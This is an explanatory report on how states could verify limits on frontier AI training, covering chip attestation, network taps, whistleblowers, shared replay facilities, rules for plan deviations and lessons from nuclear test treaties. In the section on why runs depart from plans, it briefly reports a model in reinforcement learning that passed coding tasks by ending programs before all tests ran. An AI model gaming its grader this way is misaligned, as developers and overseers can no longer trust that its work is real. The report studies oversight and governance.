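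Changing the chips would reduce the number that inspectors have to follow. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley describe a proposal that they and more than two dozen other researchers published in October 2026. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips designed only to run existing ones. The proposal is for a pause of perhaps ten years, so it doesn't fit an agreement that approves some training runs. A modified version might keep a limited, closely watched stock of training chips. Reinforcement learning would complicate this, because the new chips could still do one part of the training, generating the model's attempts.

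### Attestation

Chips with suitable security features could report what they ran. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip where the owner can't read it. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that its basic software is an approved version. This software takes fingerprints of the training code and data and signs them with the key, producing a statement called an attestation. A verifier with the matching public key can confirm that the attestation came from that chip and that nobody altered it.

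In the example, the verifier would compare the fingerprints from all 1,024 chips with those in the approved plan. If the software also numbered its statements, the developer could not delete the record of a secret run without leaving a gap in the numbering. Attestation could therefore show that the records from a known data centre are complete, without an estimate of efficiency. Baker and colleagues think it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method.

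However, the verifier has to trust the chip. A Chinese inspector would be relying on security features from an American company, and an American inspector would have the same problem at a site full of Huawei chips. Such features also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke the security of an Intel component in 2020 using a laptop, and an intelligence agency could do much more. They also mention 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in comparable technology from Intel and AMD.

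Engineers can correct faults in software but usually not in finished hardware, so faulty chips may have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect the security features of current and next-generation chips to fall short, so attestation looks more useful for an agreement in the 2030s than for one signed soon.

### Taps on the network

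A verifier can avoid relying on the chips by attaching its own devices to the cables between them. These devices, called network taps, copy a random sample of the data passing through. Both governments can study their design in advance and take some finished taps apart to check for hidden functions.

The servers in the example exchange corrections to the weights. If each server held a full copy of the model, it would send about 40 gigabytes per step under a common method. The verifier could replay a step on trusted chips and compare the resulting corrections with those the tap had recorded. This would make forgery much harder, because a false transcript would have to match data recorded by a device the developer does not control.

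Taps between servers don't detect activity inside a server. A training checkpoint of the example model is 120 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so a developer could train a second model of that size on one server without sending anything past a tap. But the server would need about 37 days to reach 10²² FLOP. To go faster, the developer would have to combine servers, which would exchange data over the network. For limits as low as MIRI's, tapping the network looks more promising than measuring power.

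A developer could disguise the exchanges as customers' queries, or use a training method in which the servers communicate only occasionally. To capture all the traffic, the taps would have to sit between individual chips. Baker and colleagues say this would mean redesigning proprietary hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. If the traffic is encrypted, the developer would also have to share the key. Precise monitoring might require one tap or sensor per chip, in which case manufacturers would have to produce millions.

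### Evidence from people

Staff may know about violations that devices miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited as contributors to GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting a secret run, the chance of at least one report would be over 99 per cent. For a team of 12, it would be 22 per cent. A run the size of the example needs few people, and a government would pick loyal ones. AI agents that do engineering work could make the team even smaller.

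Whistleblowers need a safe way to report. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send staff to an office secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same time, so its length wouldn't reveal who had reported something. Employees could use a supervised computer, with its screen hidden from both sides' representatives, to read the developer's declarations about their work and say whether anything was false. The verifier could also pay whistleblowers, as does the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded them about $600 million in 2023.

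Inspectors can also interview staff who have no intention of reporting anything. If three engineers separately give conflicting accounts of day 9 of a training run, inspectors know to examine that day more closely. But staff can rehearse a story, and there is no reliable lie detector. Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because governments could abuse it.

National intelligence agencies can search for hidden sites and intercept messages without the other state's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from such intelligence. Smaller states would have to rely on larger ones, though they might reasonably expect the United States and China to watch each other closely.

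Companies are considering something close to resident inspectors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would examine training as well as finished models and check whether the company followed its stated practices. A foreign government would have no reason to trust evaluators it had no part in choosing, but the arrangement would show how much evaluators with continuing access can learn. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also supports outside checks, stating that companies' own reports do not replace external verification. The options it lists include hardware attestation, tamper-resistant audit trails and protection for whistleblowers.

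### Six layers and their weak points

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers, each of which could in principle support a complete verification system by itself.

| Layer | What it could show in the example | What the verifier has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data the 1,024 chips used | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Features exist, but states could probably defeat them |
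| Network taps | Whether the traffic fits the declared run | The taps, and access to unencrypted data | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with replay | Whether the chips did much undeclared work | The sensors and the estimate of efficiency | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Whether staff know of another run | That someone involved will report it | Ready to set up |
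| Interviews | Whether staff accounts agree | That staff can't all lie convincingly | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites or secret projects | The agencies that supply the evidence | Already in use |

The same precautions can defeat several layers of verification. A small, loyal team working in a hidden building avoids the taps and sensors, has nobody likely to report it and never meets an interviewer. If each of the six layers had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time, but these shared weaknesses can make a miss more likely.

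Some layers strengthen others. To bypass a tap, a developer needs engineers who know how it works, and one of them might report the plan. The three layers that depend on people could start operating while engineers were still testing the other three. An agreement that began this way would offer moderate assurance about very large projects and little about runs the size of the example.

### A facility that both sides trust

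In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) found that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that treaties may have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

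Their scheme would put simple, single-purpose devices in ordinary data centres and do the confidential analysis in a separate data centre that both sides had verified. For the example run, the devices might record fingerprints and samples of the network traffic. The verified data centre would work like Shavit's trusted cluster, but would also compare the replayed segments with the recordings. Most of the complicated equipment would be in this one place, where specialists could examine it thoroughly, instead of in every data centre.

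Rivals could share such a building by guarding different parts of it. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies the chips and operates them in an inner room, so it knows the tests are genuine. The developer's side controls an outer room, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and can shield the walls against radio signals. A yes-or-no answer leaving the building is one bit, which is too small to contain the developer's 160 billion bits of weights.

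Replaying 100 segments of the example run takes about 63,000 chip-hours. To do this for 250 runs of that size a year, the facility would need about 1,800 H100s running continuously. A cluster of that size could train a model up to MIRI's ban threshold in 16 days, so the facility would itself need monitoring.

Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese, American and European researchers, discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches in a November 2026 paper from the Safe AI Forum. Judging by the names, the first would cover inspections and interviews, the second replay and cryptographic proofs, and the third chips, taps and sensors. The researchers call for work on verification that both China and the United States can trust, and say practical arrangements will need further testing with public authorities and industry. Chinese participation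 matters because Chinese inspectors are unlikely to rely on a tap or a joint facility that only Americans designed.

### What engineers have built

By late 2026 this work had reached the pilot stage. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026, in TIME) reports on a small group of engineers developing technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives more detail about two of the projects.

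Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that records network traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats the computation elsewhere. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's outputs despite small numerical differences between chips. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to confirm that a chip's memory has been wiped. One such test fills the memory with random numbers and then queries the chip about them. If the chip responds correctly and fast enough, its memory has no room left for a hidden model.

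Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The field most needs this kind of evidence, but Amodo's article describes the set-up without giving results from either project. The example run would occupy about 32 racks of four servers each, and the largest data centres have thousands of racks.

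Other work is at an earlier stage. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, explains a draft design by Naci Cankaya that would let adversaries check what happens inside each other's data centres. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute ran safety tests without exposing confidential material, using Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets only an agreed program read encrypted data. The pilot provides useful experience, but its participants were cooperating, and a treaty verifier would have to assume that the parties to the treaty were not.

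If work had begun when Harack and colleagues' report came out, their five years of serious effort would end in 2030. Baker and colleagues list only $4.1 million in funding in 2024, for one family of hardware designs, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025. Sixteen months after Harack and colleagues' report, there were only a few pilots on single racks, which suggests that 2030 is optimistic unless governments fund much more work.

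### Assurance and secrecy

Better technology alone may not bring about an agreement. Daley, a contributor to the strategy magazine War on the Rocks, begins with a dispute from early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The governments never settled the dispute, and their treaty later that year did not cover underground tests.

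Daley applies this to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs, and argues that the solutions interfere with each other. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. Hiding the secrets leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps a verifier detect violations, but also helps it infer things the other side never meant to disclose.

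Even a routine series of attestations from the example cluster would reveal when the run started, how often it stopped and how many chips failed. From several years of such records, rivals could learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where its bottlenecks are. They could store the records and learn more later with better software. The same cluster might also be used for intelligence or military work, so it is harder to monitor than a missile silo, which has only one purpose.

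As a remedy, Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else so that the inspected state can check what others collected, kept and disclosed. The joint facility is an attempt to do this. For a compliant run, it answers much of the objection, because a rival learns little more than that the replayed segments matched.

A yes-or-no check works less well when the records don't match. The cause may be a rounding error, a faulty network tap or a secret training run, and investigators can't tell which from a "no" alone. They need details to find out, but a few kilobytes could be enough to reveal a new training method. An AI auditor might investigate inside the facility, report its conclusion and then have its memory erased. Baker and colleagues consider this possible, but they don't know when such systems will be reliable enough.

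Experience with nuclear weapons suggests another answer, which is to accept some doubt. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers often mix up. IAEA safeguards check that a country's civilian programme isn't diverting material for weapons. Arms control verification lets states judge whether what they observe of one another fits their agreement. Panda and McKeon advise against designing either kind around the worst imaginable case, and say that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also limited it.

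They also recommend doing the technical work before a political opening appears. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they argued about how accurately each could measure the other's explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured a test at the other's site. The treaty came into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try out taps on the example run in both countries before either government agrees to any limits.

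This history weakens Daley's argument but doesn't refute it. The measurements of explosions were never perfect, but they were good enough for a limit that both governments already wanted. How much doubt states can tolerate in an AI agreement depends on what someone could do with an undeclared run. If a run of 10²² FLOP is usually harmless, states can accept missing a few. But if they share MIRI's fear that better algorithms could make such runs dangerous, they will want a precision that no current method offers, and the intrusion that comes with it.

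Military computing is the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can examine the infrastructure without seeing the sites. But a government that moves its secret work to a separate cluster will want to keep inspectors out of it, and that cluster can also train models. Daley adds that a state that expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage has little reason to accept any monitoring, however well the instruments protect its secrets.

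## Changes to the plan, deviations and orders to stop

Even an honest developer will rarely carry out a large training run exactly as planned, because chips fail, training becomes unstable and engineers find mistakes. An agreement must therefore specify which changes a developer may make alone, which need a new decision, and what happens when a verifier finds an unexplained difference from the plan.

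### Why runs depart from their plans

Hardware faults cause most of the interruptions. Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest model on up to 16,384 H100s, and attributes about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, the example run would stop about 13 times in 26 days. Each time, the software would reload the last checkpoint and repeat the lost steps.

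Training can also become unstable. In *PaLM* (2022), Google researchers describe about 20 sudden jumps in the prediction error of their largest model. After each one, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches of text, and the jump did not recur. The skipped text alone apparently did not cause the jumps, because training on the same batches from a different checkpoint caused none.

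Engineers improvise some repairs during training. Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model it trained on 992 chips over about two months in 2021 and 2022. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers lowered the learning rate when the error began to climb. They also tried replacing the AdamW optimiser with a simpler one, which worked badly, and switched back. If an agreement allowed only listed techniques, that experiment could have been a violation.

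Developers change the data too. While Llama 3 was training, Meta increased the share of non-English text and mathematics, added newer web pages, and cut back text it had found to be of poor quality.

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores the model's work may be flawed. OpenAI researchers report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model in training learned to pass programming tasks by ending the program before all the tests had run. Further training with such a grader reinforces the cheating, so a rule that made the developer wait weeks for permission to fix the grader would make the model less safe.

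### Three classes of change

An agreement could distinguish three kinds of change to a training plan. *Permitted changes* are those the technical body approved along with the plan, within stated limits. The developer can make them immediately, but must report them. *Amendments* alter something the reviewers relied on, so the developer must wait for a new decision before making them. *Deviations* are differences from the plan that nobody allowed in advance, whatever the reason.

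For the example run and any reinforcement learning that followed it, the limits might look like this:

| Subject | Permitted change | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Swapping in declared spares | Adding chips |
| Restarts | Repeating steps from the last checkpoint | Starting from other weights |
| Unstable training | Skipping up to 500 batches per jump, 10,000 in all | Skipping more, or adding replacement text |
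| Optimiser | Lowering the learning rate by up to half | Using a different optimiser |
| Data mixture | Moving up to 1% of tokens, in total, between approved sources | Adding a source |
| Grader | Closing a loophole | Rewarding a new kind of behaviour |

Limits on the total change matter as much as limits on each change. A developer allowed to move 1 per cent of the tokens any number of times could change a fifth of the dataset in 20 moves.

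Scher and colleagues cover changes to the training procedure in two sentences of their draft. The technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer tells it about each one "when and if" it is made. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same clause. Neither text defines "small", limits the total or sets a deadline for the report.

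Neither draft provides a procedure for amendments. A developer that wanted a larger change would presumably have to apply again, which would start another 30-day review under the book's draft. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the American and Chinese inspectors at the site could sign within hours if both were willing.

A developer that had to replace broken chips with chips from another site would wait for more than half of the example run, because this draft requires 14 days' notice for moving chips and exempts only safety and security emergencies. It would do better to declare some spares at the start, perhaps four servers with 32 chips, and inspectors could check that these were idle. The broken chips would still be counted, since the draft treats them as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

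### Four hard cases

**A restart that skips data.** When the engineers in the example skip 200 batches on day 9, they leave out 800 million tokens, or about 0.005 per cent of the dataset, which is well within the limits in the table. But a developer could invent a jump in the error to avoid text it didn't want, such as examples of a model refusing dangerous requests. The verifier can check the developer's claim by replaying the skipped batches from the same checkpoint. If the error doesn't jump, the developer must explain why it skipped them. The developer must therefore keep its records of the abandoned steps, which engineers might otherwise delete.

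The example run would finish at 9.27 × 10²³ FLOP, 3 per cent over its estimate and about 18 hours late. The 13 or so interruptions explain only part of this. With checkpoints every 37 minutes, they would add about four hours of repeated work, or 0.6 per cent of the run. If slow restarts caused the rest of the delay, the chips were idle during that time and the operation count should not have risen. If the rest of the overrun came from 450 billion extra tokens, the developer trained on text the reviewers had not approved, or used approved text more often than planned.

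The same error is far more serious near a limit. A run planned at 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP that went 3 per cent over would cross the ban threshold of 10²⁴. Under the definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft, development that breaks the training limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That assumption could trigger the draft's article on protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The article requires such actions to be necessary and proportionate and treats them as a last resort, but a treaty shouldn't let a counting error expose a developer to them. The developer could avoid the problem by programming the run to stop at a fixed number of operations.

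Adding a reinforcement learning environment halfway through training may use little computing and leave the training code unchanged. Yet an environment for practising computer break-ins could alter what the model can do more than any other item in the plan, so size is a poor test of whether this kind of change needs an amendment. New problems of an approved type, in the same sealed environment with the same grader, could be permitted. New tools, network access or a new subject should need an amendment. A reinforcement learning run of 9 × 10²² FLOP takes the example cluster only 2.6 days, so even a quick decision could arrive after the run had finished. A developer would have to submit a whole family of environments beforehand or stop and wait for the decision.

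A bug can change the order of the training data. After a restart, for instance, the software that loads the data might resume at the wrong place, so that the model sees some batches twice and others never. Nobody reports the error because nobody notices it. If the bug was in the approved code, a replay with that code will reproduce it. In that case, the developer followed the approved files, and the reviewers missed the bug too. If one server was running an old version of a library, the replay will fail, much as it would if the record were false. Either way, the run deviates from the plan, but it would be unfair to treat this like secretly adding virology papers to the training data. The agreement needs a mild response for deviations whose cause the developer can demonstrate, for instance by supplying the old library so that the verifier can repeat the faulty steps.

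### From a discrepancy to a decision

Suppose the technical body replays a segment from day 9 of the example run and gets a different result. It should first repeat the replay, which takes about 630 chip-hours and costs about $1,260 at the rent assumed earlier. If the result still differs, it can ask the developer's state for documents. Scher and colleagues' draft gives it that power but sets no deadline for an answer.

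The draft sets deadlines for disputes between states. A state that raises a concern must receive an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. In five days, the example cluster performs another 1.75 × 10²³ FLOP, almost a fifth of the run. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can ask the technical body for further evidence, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site). The host state must give access within 24 hours of the Council's order. But the Council has no deadline for its own decisions, so the run could end before the Council decides.

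The technical body can order a pause to a run or a whole class of runs, but the draft mentions only one ground for doing so, which is that monitoring has revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A model that behaves well in tests while training on undeclared data doesn't clearly meet that condition. Under another article, if the technical body can't get enough assurance that the chips aren't doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. A failed replay could therefore justify either no pause or the closure of the whole cluster, depending on how the technical body reads these clauses.

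A paused run may resume when the technical body considers it safe. Neither draft requires the body to give reasons, say what the developer must fix, or review the order after a certain time. The book's draft allows appeals against slow reviews but doesn't mention appeals against a pause. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China could each use their vetoes to cancel a pause on a domestic run, but a French developer would need one of them to take its side. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so it couldn't find either country in violation without that country's consent.

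A workable procedure would make it easy to pause a run briefly but hard to extend the pause. A pause does little lasting harm because the developer can resume from a checkpoint. For the example cluster, three idle days would cost about $147,000, or less if the chips did other declared work. An inspector could order a three-day pause if a second replay failed, without needing other evidence. To extend it, the technical body would have to give written reasons and conditions for resuming, and the developer's state could appeal to the same kind of neutral panel that would hear appeals over refused plans.

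*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests something similar for a single national project. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and thresholds set in advance would require a halt. Engineers often notice trouble first, so letting them stop a run without asking a government could save days. In OpenAI's September incident, a person was investigating within 18 minutes, while the treaty procedure allows 36 hours just to acknowledge a message.

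### What happens to the weights

Halting an unapproved run leaves a partly trained model on the disks. A developer could also finish such a run before anyone discovered it. No article in Scher and colleagues' draft settles what happens to the weights. The Council can make a state give up hardware, and the draft has a detailed procedure for certifying that a chip has been destroyed, but neither provision covers models. The article on testing models applies to those from declared training. An owner that accepted the penalties could argue that nothing stopped it from using the model.

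Making the owner delete the weights would remove most of the reward for cheating. But investigators need the weights as evidence, so the technical body should first seal a copy in a facility that both sides guard. Nobody can prove that a 20-gigabyte file has no other copies, and a government willing to hide a training run would probably keep a hidden copy. An order to delete therefore works best together with a ban on using the model or training it further, because whistleblowers or later inspections might expose violations.

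If a deviation was innocent, deleting the finished model would waste about $1.3 million of computing. The developer could instead go back to the last checkpoint before the mistake and continue from there. If the bug in the data order went unnoticed for two days, this would cost about $100,000. Allowing developers to do this would also give engineers a reason to report mistakes early.

### False alarms over many runs

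A check that rarely raises a false alarm in one run can raise many across all the runs covered by an agreement. If each check has a false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes 250 honest runs a year, with 100 replayed segments each.

| False-alarm rate per replay | Chance of an alarm in one honest run | Alarms a year in 250 runs |
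|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 125 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 25 |
| 0.055% | 5% | 14 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 2 or 3 |

The 0.5 and 0.055 per cent rates are those Su and colleagues measured before and after adding a safety margin to their replay test.

Suppose that five of the 250 runs contain real violations, and that replaying 100 segments of a run has a 65 per cent chance of exposing a violation. At a false-alarm rate of 0.055 per cent per segment, the technical body would flag about three dishonest runs and 13 honest ones in a year, so four out of five flags would be wrong. At 0.5 per cent, it would flag almost 100 honest runs, and officials would soon learn to ignore the flags. They also couldn't investigate every flagged run with a challenge inspection, because Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country.

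Repeating a failed replay removes false alarms caused by chance. If nine in ten disappeared on the second run, the 14 alarms a year would fall to one or two. Repetition won't help when the cause is systematic, such as a new type of chip that always rounds differently, so the verifier should also vary the hardware.

### Who decides what the evidence means

Someone still has to judge the remaining alarms, which is the basis of an objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a US–China deal. The plan's instruments can reveal a gap in a company's computing accounts, but an official must decide whether the gap is a clerical error or a sign of a secret project. The threat of losing its chips may deter a government that knows it is cheating, but it does much less to stop a regulator from interpreting an ambiguous result in her own side's favor.

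*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven ways the plan could run into trouble, including a collapse of the first treaty and unexpected difficulty in developing verification technology. One objection to this list is that the plan could also fail with a treaty in force and every instrument working, because the people in charge explain the warnings away. The proposed remedy is a public standard of conduct for officials, including admitting mistakes and telling the truth even when it harms their own interests. This would do no harm, but the officials most likely to deceive themselves would also think they were meeting the standard.

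Several other answers seem more promising, though none removes judgement altogether.

Negotiators could decide in advance how to respond to a given result, for example that two failed replays on different chips always lead to a pause. Officials would then have to justify making an exception rather than ordering the pause. However, such rules cover only the situations their drafters anticipated.

Plan A relies partly on having several governments judge any alarm. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their introduction to the plan that there would be no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. If the American government judged an alarm leniently, the Chinese government would judge it more suspiciously. This makes a warning harder to bury, but it doesn't show which government is right, and a rival has its own reasons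 to see a violation.

The technical body could also test the officials who judge deviations. Cooperating developers could plant a few harmless deviations each year, and the body could count how many the officials found and how many they dismissed. This would at least show whether the officials were becoming careless.

### Open Skies and the 150-kiloton limit

Two earlier agreements deal with changes and small breaches in more detail than the AI drafts do.

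The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. The observing state submits a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off, and the observed state has four hours to accept it or propose changes. It may propose changes only because of the weather, the condition of an airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules for flight plans, and the changes may not prevent any part of its territory from being observed. If the two sides can't agree within eight hours of the original submission, the observing state can cancel the flight without it counting against its quota. A state that prohibits or cancels a flight must explain why in writing to all members within seven days.

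After takeoff, the crew may leave the approved route because of bad weather, technical trouble, a medical emergency or certain instructions from air traffic control. Everyone on board, including monitors from the observed state, must be told immediately. If the aircraft has to go more than 50 kilometres off course, the observed state can require all sensors to be switched off beyond that limit.

The roles are reversed in an AI agreement, where the state under inspection writes the plan. But three of the treaty's ideas would transfer well: deadlines in hours, a closed list of reasons for changes, and a rule that lets people respond to an emergency but not gain from it. For example, a developer could be allowed to make an urgent repair outside the permitted limits, provided the resulting weights stayed in the data centre until reviewers had examined the repair.

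The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited US and Soviet nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Weapons designers couldn't predict the size of an explosion exactly, so a test could exceed the limit by accident. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the two governments' understanding on such cases. "One or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would examine each breach to make sure it wasn't part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

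The understanding never defined "slight". In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a memorandum he wrote as head of the US arms control agency, Iklé (1976) called it "too loose" and asked for considerably tighter criteria. The White House kept the formula. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, Scowcroft told the American negotiator not to commit to a specific size for a permissible breach. The same memorandum allowed the United States to keep testing weapons designed for yields up to 150 kilotons, which left no margin for an explosion larger than planned.

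An AI agreement could avoid this vagueness by setting a numerical limit, such as an overrun of up to 1 per cent in no more than one run in a hundred. It could also be stricter, because a developer can count operations during a run and stop at the limit, whereas nobody can stop a nuclear explosion at 150 kilotons. A bug that goes unnoticed during a run is closer to the nuclear case, because the developer learns of it only afterwards.

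The treaty also shows how badly arguments over evidence can go. Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, recalls the "yield wars" that followed. Accusations of Soviet cheating leaked to American newspaper columnists, and scientists couldn't refute them because the same seismic data could support an estimate above or below the 150-kiloton limit. British seismologists allowed better for the hard rock under the Soviet site and produced lower estimates, but the American side took years to accept that these were more accurate. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation in 1974, wrote that he still didn't know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit.

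The other way to handle doubtful cases was to keep quiet about them. According to the National Security Archive (2013), US and Soviet underground nuclear tests sometimes released radioactive gas that crossed borders, despite the 1963 treaty against it. A "gentlemen's agreement" spared both governments public criticism over these possible breaches. Keeping quiet may prevent a minor lapse from wrecking a treaty, but it leaves other members unable to tell leniency from collusion. Discussing small deviations in training runs confidentially, then publishing a yearly count of them, might reduce both risks.

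The negotiators found one way to avoid judging motive. The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosives for engineering, and no inspector could have proved what an explosion was for. So, as Ifft describes, the two governments treated every explosion inside a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and every explosion elsewhere as a peaceful one, covered by a separate treaty. An AI agreement could likewise treat any unreported change as a deviation, whatever the developer's motive, and consider that motive only when choosing the penalty.
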